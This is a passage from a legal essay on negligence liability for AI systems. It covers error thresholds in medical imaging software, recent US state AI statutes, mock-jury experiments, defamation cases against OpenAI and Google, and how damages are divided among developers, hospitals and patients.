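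A more basic fault of both limits is that software could satisfy them by flagging every scan. A rule about errors has to cover false alarms as well as misses, and account for the cost of each. If a false alarm costs $2,000, setting A is right and the 10% limit is not lax. A legislature could set the break-even ratio and let each hospital work out its threshold from its own error counts, but the main American AI statutes do not do this.

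### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". The term means unlawful differences in how a system treats or affects protected groups. The Act covered decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters.

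A company that met the Act's detailed requirements, such as documentation for developers and yearly impact assessments for most deployers, was presumed to have used reasonable care. A company also had a defence if it found and fixed a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise followed recognised guidance. The Act named the AI Risk Management Framework, from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI.

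Neither the presumption nor the defence would have helped in an ordinary negligence case, because both applied only to lawsuits brought by the state attorney general. Only the attorney general could enforce the 2024 Act, so a rejected job applicant could not sue under it.

The Act also set no error rate. A deployer's impact assessment had to include any metrics it used to evaluate the system, but the deployer chose the metrics and no figure counted as a pass. A lender would have known that it had to look for differences between groups in how often its software turned away people who would have repaid, but the Act did not specify how large a difference was acceptable or how many extra defaults the lender should risk to reduce it.

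Nobody has enforced this duty. It was due to start in February 2026, but the legislature postponed it to 30 June. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May, and Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* notes that the attorney general promised not to enforce the old law that summer. The new law starts on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The repeal appears to take effect on the same date, so the old duty is probably still in law for a few more weeks.

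The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), contains no duty of reasonable care. Developers must instead tell deployers about a system's known limitations. Deployers must explain the system's role to people they turn down with its help, and offer them human review where that is commercially reasonable. Complying with the new law is not a defence under any other law. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from a privacy group, criticises the loss of the duty of care and of mandatory risk management programmes.

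The new law could still affect negligence cases by creating evidence. Developers and deployers must keep relevant records for at least three years, and a written warning about a limitation would make it hard for a deployer to claim it didn't know about that limitation. But most of the law's requirements do not apply to medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees, so it would add little to a case about missed bleeds.

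### From a duty of care to a published plan

California's legislature tried to apply reasonable care to the largest AI models in *SB 1047*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties. It would also have required each developer to write a safety protocol. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), the protocol would have had to contain protections that satisfied the duty of reasonable care, and requirements objective enough for someone to check whether the developer had met them.

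This division of work was sensible because the developer, which knew its model best, would have written specific rules, and a court could still have found those rules too weak. But the bill did not state how likely a critical harm had to be before the risk became unreasonable.

The California Legislature's *SB 53*, passed a year later, leaves out the general duty. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. It also bars retaliation against employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public safety. The framework must describe the thresholds a developer uses to decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities, but the developer sets those thresholds.

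New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's.

| Law | What companies must do | What the law leaves open | Status in early December 2026 |
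|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 | Use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Which error rates are acceptable | Unenforced, with a replacement due in January 2027 |
| Colorado, 2026 | Disclose, explain and offer human review | Whether the company chose its threshold carefully | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| California, SB 1047 | Use reasonable care and not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | How much risk is unreasonable | Vetoed |
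| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report incidents | Whether the framework is good enough | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Whether the framework is good enough | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

Legislators have thus moved from requiring care to requiring disclosure. Developers can more easily tell whether they have complied with a disclosure rule, but compliance is weaker evidence that they took care. A violation may also be weak evidence of negligence. If a developer reports an incident two days late, a claimant who relies on negligence per se will face the problem in *Brown v. Shyne*, because the late report does not show that the developer released the model carelessly. A developer would be in a weaker position if it had skipped a test promised in its published framework, especially if the test would have revealed the danger.

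### When federal law takes over

Federal law can displace state negligence law, which lawyers call preemption. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the US Supreme Court barred a claim that a car should have had an airbag, because a federal rule had deliberately let manufacturers choose among safety systems. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) barred certain claims about medical devices that had gone through the FDA's full approval process. But most AI medical software reaches the market through a less demanding process called clearance, and in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) the Court declined to find broad preemption for a device cleared that way. A hospital's software supplier therefore cannot count on clearance to stop a lawsuit.

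Lowenstein Sandler also cites a Trump administration executive order that challenges state AI laws. An executive order cannot by itself override state negligence law, and Congress has not passed a general statute that does so for AI.

EU law uses technical standards more directly. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a company has met the Act's requirements if it follows officially recognised standards that cover them. That presumption concerns regulation, as Hurwitz and Lu point out, and its effect on a damages claim depends on each member state's law.

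### What courts do with technical standards

Hurwitz and Lu examined 107 reported American decisions about industry standards for products such as ladders, bicycle helmets and cars. They found that complying with a standard almost never wins a case by itself, and failing to comply rarely loses one. Their sample came from keyword searches and is not comprehensive. They had ChatGPT look for patterns in their case summaries and draft the two parts of the article that report and apply the findings, before a human revised them. At least one footnote merges two different cases. The main finding is still credible because it fits *The T.J. Hooper*, in which Judge Hand refused to let an industry set its own standard.

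Courts often look first at whom a standard applies to. American workplace-safety rules bind employers, so some judges have refused to let claimants use them against machine manufacturers. AI developers could make the same argument about a standard for hospitals that deploy their software.

A technical standard's publication date also affects what it can prove. In *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002), a standard published in 1975 could not by itself prove what the industry knew in 1974. In *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), however, the court let a claimant use a later standard to show that a safer design had been feasible. A claimant could use a 2027 AI standard to show that a safeguard was possible in 2026, but would need other evidence that the developer should have known to adopt it.

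Judges may also consider who wrote the standard. A federal court in Georgia trusted ISO standards partly because of how they were developed. In *Fayerweather v. Menard* (2003), a Wisconsin court noted concerns about whether a standards committee represented a broad range of interests.

Citing a technical standard may not protect a company from liability. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the judge let Tesla cite an industry scale of driving automation, on which its system needed constant supervision by the driver, but the jury still ordered the company to pay more than $240 million. The scale classifies systems without testing whether they are safe, so it could not have shown that Tesla's design was reasonable. Compliance seems to help more against punitive damages, which courts generally refuse to award against companies that followed the relevant standards.

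### What the NIST framework and a company's own promises can prove

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) expects businesses to use governance frameworks to demonstrate reasonable care, even though Colorado law no longer requires them. NIST's framework is voluntary, and Choi finds its principles too broad to produce much agreement. The framework leaves metrics and thresholds to "human judgment" and acknowledges a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods". A bicycle-helmet standard can set performance criteria for a laboratory to test, but ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's management system, so a company could in principle be certified and still sell software that misses half of all bleeds.

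These documents are more useful for showing whether a company looked for a problem. Measuring risk is one of the four main functions in NIST's framework, so a developer that never measured its false alarms would struggle to explain why. A developer that did measure them could show that it knew about them when it chose its threshold, but not that the threshold was right. In Hurwitz and Lu's example, a company has a governance process for a companion chatbot but no plan for teenagers who talk about harming themselves. Its compliance would be only one of many relevant facts.

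Some AI developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they will test for and the safeguards they will adopt. A claimant could use a framework to prove that the developer foresaw a danger named in it. Breaking a company policy can also be evidence of negligence. In *Commonwealth v. Angelo Todesca Corp.* (2006), a Massachusetts criminal case, a reversing truck killed a police officer. The truck lacked the alarm that company policy required, and the court treated this as evidence of carelessness.

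However, a policy does not usually create a new legal duty. Hurwitz and Lu explain that courts typically require proof that someone relied on the promise or that it increased the risk. Still, a developer's lawyers may advise it to promise as little as possible, because breaking a promise hurts a developer more in court than never having made it. Mandatory publication under SB 53 partly offsets this incentive, because a claimant can point to safeguards that rival developers have published.

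The thresholds in these frameworks mostly concern how capable a model can become before it needs stronger safeguards. They do not set an acceptable rate of harmful answers or of refusals to harmless questions. Britain's draft safety principles for self-driving vehicles likewise describe behaviour without setting a crash rate. All these documents leave others to decide the acceptable balance between the two kinds of error.

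### Should following a standard protect a company?

The first argument for a safe harbour is predictability. A hospital has to choose one threshold for thousands of patients, but each lawsuit concerns only one of them. One jury might blame the hospital for a missed bleed and another for needless surgery after a false alarm, and no threshold would have avoided both claims. If the hospital could rely on a published standard, it could defend the same threshold in both cases.

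Expertise is the other main advantage. A committee can study everyone a threshold affects, including the healthy people who never appear in court. A committee with an epidemiologist on it would probably have considered how many young patients with healthy eyes would test positive for glaucoma, which the judges in *Helling v. Carey* ignored.

The companies that a standard governs often have the most staff available to write it, and they may write their existing practices into it. Some standards will also be out of date when a court applies them. Hurwitz and Lu observe that safety standards have historically followed years of accidents and litigation, whereas committees are writing AI standards before much of that experience exists. Colorado tied its 2024 defence to the "latest version" of NIST's framework, which would have kept companies up to date with NIST but not necessarily with the technology.

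The most serious objection is that a company can comply without being safe. A company that is protected because it held the right meetings and kept the right documents would have little reason to find out how often its system fails. Colorado's defence was better designed in this respect, because it applied only after a company had found and fixed a violation.

For now, a rebuttable presumption seems better than a safe harbour. It would give companies some predictability, and claimants could still prove that a standard was inadequate. It should apply only to a standard that requires a company to measure both kinds of error on people like those the system will affect, and to justify its threshold with those figures. The company should lose the presumption if it knew about a specific danger the standard missed. A fixed expiry date would force the committee to revisit its work. NIST's framework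 and ISO/IEC 42001 would not qualify as they stand, because a company can follow either without showing that its threshold is reasonable.

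## How do courts and jurors judge one error against an overall error rate?

A hospital can justify its decision threshold only by counting errors across thousands of scans, but a trial will usually be about one patient's scan, and the court already knows how it turned out. In the earlier example of 10,000 brain scans, setting B missed 10 of 200 bleeds, and a hospital that used it had taken reasonable care if each false alarm cost $200. Suppose one of those ten patients sues. The hospital's lawyer can correctly say that the software catches 95% of bleeds, but the court still has to decide whether the hospital could have avoided missing hers at a reasonable cost.

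### Ten misses with different causes

Suppose that four of the ten missed bleeds were on scans from an old machine whose images the software reads badly. Adjusting the software for that machine would cost $20,000 per 10,000 scans, add no false alarms and catch three of the four. If a miss costs $100,000 on average, the adjustment would prevent $300,000 of harm, so the hospital is in breach for not making it, even though its overall miss rate of 5% looked acceptable before anyone asked about the old machine. The hospital owes damages to the three patients whose bleeds the adjustment would have caught, but not to the other seven.

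A low overall error rate is therefore an answer only to the complaint that the threshold should have been lower for everybody, which the court needs the totals for everybody to judge. If the patient complains instead that the hospital should have adjusted the software for the old machine, the court needs the figures for that machine.

Lawyers could take this too far, because after any miss they can describe a group so small that the software failed everyone in it, such as left-handed women of 43 scanned on a Tuesday. A fair comparison uses a group that the hospital could have recognised beforehand and had some reason to treat differently, such as patients scanned on the old machine.

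Courts sometimes accept an accident by itself as evidence of carelessness, under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). The doctrine applies to accidents that rarely happen without carelessness, such as a barrel falling out of a warehouse window. In this example, only three of the ten misses resulted from carelessness, so a miss alone is weak evidence of it. A patient whose scan came from the old machine has a much better case, and running her scan through the adjusted software would show whether she was one of the three.

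There is also a dispute about whether courts should hear the overall record. American evidence law generally bars a driver from defending himself with proof that he drove carefully for the previous twenty years. Courts are more willing to hear that a product has caused no earlier accidents, provided the conditions were similar. In *Lewis*, the English case about the cricket ball, the High Court criticised a judge for ignoring such a record. The record is indispensable when the complaint is about a threshold, but much less useful when the complaint is that a robotaxi drove on with a pedestrian underneath it.

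Knowing the outcome can also distort a juror's view of the risk. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this in a 1995 experiment about a city that could have taken precautions against a flood. Three-quarters of the people who judged the risk in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the precautions. A majority of those who were told that the flood had happened said the city was negligent for not taking precautions.

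### What mock jurors made of the software's opinion

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested how people judge a radiologist who misses something when software has also read the scan. In their experiment, published in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025, 652 US adults read about a missed brain bleed and another 682 about a missed cancer. Each person read one of five versions and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table gives the share who sided with the patient, from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

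| Version | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, false omission rate of 1% disclosed | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, false discovery rate of 50% disclosed | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of a case. In the brain bleed case, a correct flag from the software raised the share of participants siding with the patient from 56.3% to 72.9%, a statistically significant increase. A miss by the software made no significant difference unless participants also learned its error rate.

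Bernstein calls the first effect an "AI penalty". He suggests in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* that people tend to think AI "is magic and gets everything perfect". That belief may explain part of the penalty, but a radiologist who has been warned also has more reason to look again. None of the five versions included a warning from a human colleague, so the experiment cannot show how much of the penalty is specific to AI.

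The two error rates in the table need careful definition:

- The false discovery rate is the share of the software's flags that are wrong.
- The false omission rate is the share of the scans it clears that do contain the condition.

In the brain-scan example, setting B flags 1,366 scans, of which 1,176 are false alarms, so its false discovery rate is 86%. It clears 8,634 scans, of which 10 show a bleed, so its false omission rate is about 0.12%. Both lawyers could truthfully describe this result to the jury, the patient's by saying that the software misses one bleed in 20 and the hospital's by saying that it is wrong about one cleared scan in 863.

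Disclosing a false discovery rate of 50% cut support for the brain-bleed patient from 72.9% to 48.8%. Some drop makes sense if participants had assumed that the software was nearly perfect. But a rate of 50% means that half the flagged scans do show a bleed, and the example's threshold for acting was only a 0.2% chance of one. Even if the scan looked so normal to the radiologist that the odds of a bleed fell twentyfold, the chance would still be almost 5%. Participants were about as forgiving as if there had been no software, even though the flag gave the radiologist a strong reason for caution.

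The 1% false omission rate could also mislead jurors. In the example, 2% of scans show a bleed, so a program that never flagged anything would have a false omission rate of just 2%. A jury that hears either figure also needs to know how common the condition is.

In March 2026 the same team published a follow-up in *Nature Health* that gave the brain-bleed case to 282 new participants. In every version, the software flagged the scan and the radiologist cleared it. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, already knowing about the flag. Only 74 of 140 (52.9%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan first without the software and then again after the flag.

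Participants seem to have given the radiologist credit for extra effort even though it did not help the patient. Negligence law partly requires jurors to do this, but the experiment did not measure whether reading twice catches more bleeds. If it doesn't, a hospital that adopts the practice would be paying mainly for protection in court. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Baird adds that radiologists already have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients undergo needless follow-up tests as a result.

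All of these percentages come from people who read a short scenario. Real jurors hear rival experts, argue about the evidence and have to reach a verdict together, and most malpractice cases settle before reaching a jury. The directions of the effects are therefore more believable than their sizes, although the two experiments produced similar results (72.9% and 74.7%) when the software flagged the bleed and participants heard no error rate. A bigger limitation is that every patient in these scenarios was harmed by a missed diagnosis, so no participant judged a radiologist who trusted a false alarm and harmed a healthy patient.

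An experiment in Germany and the United States suggests that professional experts may respond to AI advice much as lay jurors do. German courts usually appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides a malpractice case. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 248 German doctors, 1,202 American adults and 1,358 German adults about a cancer patient harmed by her chemotherapy dose. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

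When the AI recommended the standard dose, Americans rated the reasonableness of a doctor who accepted the advice at 5.45 on average, and that of one who rejected it at 4.74. The German doctors' ratings were 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, all three groups rated accepting and rejecting the advice similarly. This is some evidence against the earlier worry that a doctor takes a bigger legal risk by following AI away from customary care, but it is limited because the participants rated reasonableness and did not deliver verdicts.

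### A false accusation in Georgia

Judges have faced the same problem in cases about false statements. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) describes one such case, in which a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT in 2023 to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights organisation. ChatGPT correctly summarised the passages he pasted in. When he gave it a link instead, it replied that it could not open documents, but after repeated attempts it produced a summary in which the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. Riehl confirmed within about 90 minutes that the lawsuit contained no such accusation. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

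In May 2025 a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three separate grounds: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he admitted that he had suffered no loss. The ruling on fault was therefore not essential to the result, but it is the ground relevant to error rates.

Georgia requires a defamation claimant to prove at least negligence, judged against a reasonable publisher. Because the court considered Walters a public figure on gun rights, he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or was aware that it probably was. He argued that OpenAI was negligent in releasing ChatGPT at all, since it knew the system would produce false statements. The court answered that this would be "a standard of strict liability, not negligence" (quoted in *ChatGPT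 Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog). Under Walters's argument, anyone who operated a large language model would be liable for its mistakes, however much care they took.

The court was right about that. Even the careful hospital at setting B knows it will miss about ten bleeds. But OpenAI's care went largely untested, because Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done and did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who described the company's efforts to avoid errors as industry-leading. Goldman, a law professor, points out that a company as dominant as OpenAI more or less sets its own industry standard. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, leading the industry would not be enough if a worthwhile precaution was available.

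Walters could have argued more narrowly that ChatGPT should have kept refusing to summarize the document after telling Riehl that it could not read the link. Such refusals would have denied users almost no useful answers, however accurate ChatGPT was overall, because a summary of an unread document can be right only by luck. Whether OpenAI could have made ChatGPT refuse reliably in 2023 is a technical question, and Walters needed an expert to answer it.

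### Google's summaries in Munich

A year later, the Regional Court of Munich ruled against Google without considering how careful it had been. The case, LG München I (2026), concerned AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows with its search results. Two related publishers found that a search for the name of their online shop and the German word for "scam" produced an overview that began "Yes" and described subscription traps. Google's autocomplete had suggested adding the word for "scam". The system had apparently confused the publishers with other companies, and the first source it cited, an article by a law firm, was unrelated to the publishers.

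The publishers sought an order to stop the statements, not damages. Under sections 1004 and 823 of the German Civil Code, a court can order a person who infringes a protected right, including a company's reputation, to stop, whether or not they were at fault. The court treated the overviews as Google's own statements because they contained conclusions that appeared on none of the linked pages. On 28 May 2026 it issued an interim injunction against most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

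| | *Walters v. OpenAI* | Munich ruling |
|---|---|---|
| What the claimant sought | Damages | An order to stop |
| Did the claimant have to prove fault? | Yes | No |
| Warnings and checking by users | Helped OpenAI | Did not help Google |
| Complaint to the company before suing | No request for a correction | Yes, by email and online form |

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. German law generally requires fault before a defendant must pay damages, so Google's care would matter if the publishers sought damages. American constitutional law bars states from imposing strict liability for defamation on matters of public concern.

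Courts disagree about warnings. Google argued that users know they should not trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The Munich judges replied that a false statement is not excused because users can check it, and that overviews would lose much of their value if users had to check every link. The judges' view seems better when a company promotes a system as a way to avoid reading the sources. Riehl was an unusual reader because he already knew about the lawsuit and doubted the answer.

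The Munich judges did not consider how often AI Overviews are right. At Google's scale, even a very accurate system makes many errors. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, cites tests that found mistakes about 10% of the time and calculates that this would mean 16,000 false summaries a second. That figure is too high because it assumes that every Google search produces an overview, but on the same assumption a system with one-hundredth of the error rate would still make 160 errors a second. Schneier thinks forcing Google to make such errors exceedingly rare would be a good outcome. The injunction is much narrower, because it covers only particular statements about two companies.

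Notice of an error reduces the burden of checking. Before anyone complains, Google knows that some overviews are false but not which ones, and checking them all would be an enormous burden. After a complaint, it can check just the overview in question. The judges said Google could have compared the overview with its sources, and that it had not done so even after the publishers complained. They left open whether a duty to check might begin only after a complaint. A court applying the Hand formula could well find a breach on the same facts, since a few minutes' work would have prevented serious harm to a business.

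Google told the court that the disputed text no longer appeared. The judges granted the injunction anyway, partly because nobody could be sure that the algorithms would not produce it again. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google plans to appeal.

### Ford's memo and the price of a life

A developer that wants to defend its threshold needs a record of its reasons for choosing it. American companies have long feared that such a record will be used against them, largely because of the Ford Pinto case. In 1972 a Pinto stalled on a California freeway, another car hit it from behind, and it caught fire. The driver, Lilly Gray, died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was severely burned. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.*, a jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut them to $3.5 million, and an appeals court upheld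 that amount in 1981.

The case became famous for a Ford memo about a safety improvement to fuel systems. The improvement would have cost $11 for each of 12.5 million vehicles, or about $137 million. It would have prevented 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and 2,100 vehicle fires, which Ford valued at $49.5 million, counting each death at $200,000. With the other figures unchanged, the benefits would have exceeded the cost if each death had been valued at more than about $690,000.

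Most people misremember Ford's memo, which put a dollar value on a life. *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), by the legal scholar Gary Schwartz, explains that Ford wrote the memo for the federal safety regulator and took the value of a life from that regulator. It also explains that the memo concerned rollovers in American vehicles generally, not rear-end collisions in Pintos. The *Grimshaw* jury never saw the memo, but jurors did hear that Ford knew the Pinto's tank was vulnerable and that a set of changes costing $15.30 per car would have made it much safer.

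In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist Kip Viscusi tested whether jurors punish companies for comparing the costs and benefits of safety. His mock jurors read about a carmaker that had decided against a safety improvement. He varied whether the company had done a cost-benefit analysis and what value it had placed on a life. Jurors tended to punish the company more if it had done the analysis. A company that places a higher value on life will make more safety improvements, but the higher value led jurors to give larger punitive awards, apparently because they used the company's figure as a starting point for their own.

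### Does it pay to write the tradeoff down?

Viscusi's jurors reacted badly to numbers that might have reassured Bernstein's jurors, perhaps because they saw a price per life rather than an error rate. Jurors learn from an error rate that a system is fallible, but they take a price per life to mean that a company knowingly let people die to save money. The error rates also helped a radiologist, who had not chosen them. A developer would be defending its own choice of threshold, so it cannot assume that jurors would be as sympathetic.

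Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* quotes Walters's argument that OpenAI's repeated warnings about unreliable output proved it knew it was circulating false information. The judge counted the warnings in OpenAI's favour. A general warning that a system makes mistakes is fairly safe to publish, at least in Georgia, but an internal message about a specific fault that could be fixed cheaply and wasn't is much more dangerous to a company, as it was for Ford.

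Keeping no record also carries risk. Suppose the hospital had stayed at setting A and never recorded why. The patient's expert could still calculate that moving to B would have cost $137,200 and avoided 10 misses, or $13,720 per miss. The patient's lawyer could then tell the jury that the hospital would not spend $13,720 to save a patient from a missed bleed. The hospital would face much the same accusation as Ford, with no document showing that it had considered the patients who would have had false alarms.

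The hospital at B would do better with a record showing that it had considered C and found that 882 more healthy patients would have a false alarm, and perhaps a needless procedure, for every extra bleed caught. Jurors would probably accept a comparison between two groups of patients more readily than one between patients and money, though neither Viscusi nor Bernstein tested this. The record would have to be honest, because if the hospital really rejected C to save staff time, its emails would probably show that.

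This danger is mainly American. English judges try nearly all negligence claims without a jury, rarely award punitive damages, and have to explain how they weighed the evidence.

### Rules of evidence that could help

Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence already lets American judges exclude evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. The rule might keep out a memo like Ford's, which was about a different kind of accident. It is unlikely to keep out a developer's analysis of the threshold in dispute, and it shouldn't, because that analysis may be the best evidence of whether the threshold was reasonable.

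Rule 407 generally bars using repairs made after an injury to prove negligence, so a patient generally cannot use the fact that a hospital lowered its threshold after her injury to prove that the old threshold was negligent. This matters for software because developers update it constantly and would be slower to fix it if every update could be used as evidence of negligence. But the rule does not protect an analysis written before the injury, and many courts also admit investigations carried out afterwards.

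A privilege would go further by letting a company keep its analysis secret. American courts have mostly refused to recognise a general privilege for self-critical analysis. Congress created a limited one for health care in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which covers certain safety reviews that hospitals prepare for specialist patient safety organisations. Extending it to AI developers might encourage them to count their errors more honestly. But it would also deprive injured people of those counts and let companies publish flattering analyses while keeping the others secret.

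In a 2015 article, Viscusi proposed that companies should value lives more highly in their analyses and that the law should protect them for doing so. A narrow version of this seems best for AI. The jury would use the whole analysis to decide whether the tradeoff was reasonable, but could not award punitive damages merely because the company had made the calculation. Judges can already instruct juries this way, although jurors may find the instruction hard to follow. The protection should apply only if the company counted both kinds of error and used a defensible value for the harm, such as the one government agencies use. A company that valued a life at $200,000 today would still have to justify that figure to the jury.

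## How is liability divided among developers, deployers and users?

Several parties can contribute to one missed diagnosis. Suppose a woman goes to an English hospital with a headache after a fall. The hospital's software clears her brain scan, the radiologist agrees, and she goes home with a bleed that leaves her disabled. A small company built the software on a general-purpose AI model from a much larger developer. Six weeks earlier, the developer had updated the model, which then missed one kind of thin bleed more often. The small company passed the update on without retesting its software, and the hospital did not check it either. The further a party is from the patient, the harder it is for her to show that it owed her a duty of care.

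### Who owed her a duty?

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce considers that a radiologist owes the patient a duty whether she reads the scan alone or with AI, according to A&O Shearman. The radiologist here could see the scan and the patient's notes, but she had no way of knowing that the software had become worse at finding thin bleeds. She was probably careless if a competent radiologist would have spotted the bleed unaided, but probably not if it was too faint for that.

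The NHS Trust, the public body that runs the hospital, chose the software and its threshold, and could compare the software's output with what doctors later found. It is liable for its employees' negligence, so it would pay damages if the radiologist had been careless. It also has a non-delegable duty, which means it stays responsible for patients' safety when it hands part of the work to someone else. Mandagere explains that the duty covers AI tools because diagnosis is an integral part of the care a Trust has taken on. In the taskforce's view, a Trust could be liable for a fault in a supplier's diagnostic tool even after taking all reasonable steps.

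Suing the Trust is therefore the woman's easiest route. It is less clear what counts as a fault in the tool. A non-delegable duty normally makes a hospital answer for a contractor's carelessness, not for every bad result, so she would presumably have to show that someone in the chain had been careless. Otherwise the Trust would have to pay for every bleed its software missed, even at a well-chosen threshold. (Most American courts treat a hospital as providing a service, not as selling the devices it uses, so product liability claims usually go to the manufacturer.)

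The small company, as application developer, knew exactly what its software was for and could have tested each new version on old scans with known outcomes. The taskforce thinks such a company may owe the patient a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, would be hard for radiologists to detect and would cause harm. The condition about detection resembles the rule in *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), where the House of Lords held that a manufacturer owes a duty to consumers when its product reaches them "with no reasonable possibility of intermediate examination". A radiologist's review of each scan is a real examination only if she has a fair chance of catching the mistake.

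Mandagere notes that the taskforce cites the Canadian case *Hollis v Dow Corning* (1995) as an example of liability split between a doctor and a supplier. The manufacturer had not adequately warned surgeons that its breast implants could rupture inside the body. It could not escape liability by arguing that the surgeon might not have passed a warning on to the patient.

The taskforce adds that sending out safety updates makes it more likely that an application developer has assumed a duty. A&O Shearman thinks the reasons to send them probably still outweigh this risk, because a company that doesn't fix a known fault increases the chance of injury and may owe a duty anyway.

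The developer of the general-purpose model knew that it had changed the model, but may not have known that anyone was using it to read brain scans. The taskforce thinks such a developer is unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. A developer that advertised its model to hospitals would find it much harder to argue that this use was unforeseeable.

Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce's view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. If the software sent patients home without a radiologist seeing their scans, its suppliers could hardly rely on her to catch mistakes.

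When outsiders deliberately misuse a general-purpose model, the taskforce compares its developer to a knife manufacturer, who knows that some buyers will commit crimes but is not normally liable for them. It expects few exceptions, such as for an obviously dangerous system without suitable safeguards. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison, because misuse of a powerful model could do far more damage than a knife. It also cites *Begum v Maran* (2021), in which the Court of Appeal allowed a claim to proceed against a shipbroker that had sold a ship likely to end up in a dangerous Bangladeshi scrapyard.

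### Dividing the damages

If more than one party is liable, the court has to divide the damages. Suppose the woman's loss is £1 million. The court finds her 10% responsible because she ignored written advice to come back if the headache got worse. It puts 30% on the Trust and 60% on the small company, and finds that the model developer owed her no duty.

Comparative fault reduces a claimant's damages by her own share of responsibility, so she is entitled to £900,000. English lawyers call this contributory negligence, which can reduce damages but never eliminate them. In most American states, a claimant whose share passes a set limit, usually half, gets nothing.

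Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the claimant can collect the whole award from any one defendant, which can then seek contribution from the others, meaning repayment of their shares. The rules give different results only if somebody cannot pay:

| Rule | What the company can pay | Patient receives | Trust bears | Company bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
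| Several | Its full share | £900,000 | £300,000 | £600,000 |
| Several | £100,000 | £400,000 | £300,000 | £100,000 |
| Joint and several | Its full share | £900,000 | £300,000 | £600,000 |
| Joint and several | £100,000 | £900,000 | £800,000 | £100,000 |

The patient bears the risk of the company's insolvency under several liability, while the Trust bears it under joint and several liability. English law uses joint and several liability when two wrongdoers cause the same injury, but many American states have limited or abolished it. An EU directive on defective products makes the manufacturer of a product and the manufacturer of a defective component jointly and severally liable. The directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

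Under England's Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, the Trust can claim contribution only from someone who is also liable to the patient. If the model developer owed her no duty, the Trust cannot use the Act to recover anything from the developer, however bad the update was. The Trust would need a contractual right to payment, and Clyde & Co stresses the importance of strong indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses) when a Trust buys AI.

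The woman also has to prove that the update changed the result. Running her scan through the old and new versions of the model could show this, provided the developer had kept the old one. The taskforce suggests that courts could draw inferences against a defendant whose failure to keep records left a gap in the evidence. It also mentions *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), in which the House of Lords let claimants succeed by proving that a defendant had materially increased the risk, because scientists could not establish whose breach had caused the disease. Her claim is for personal injury, the only area in which courts have applied that approach.

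### The company in the middle

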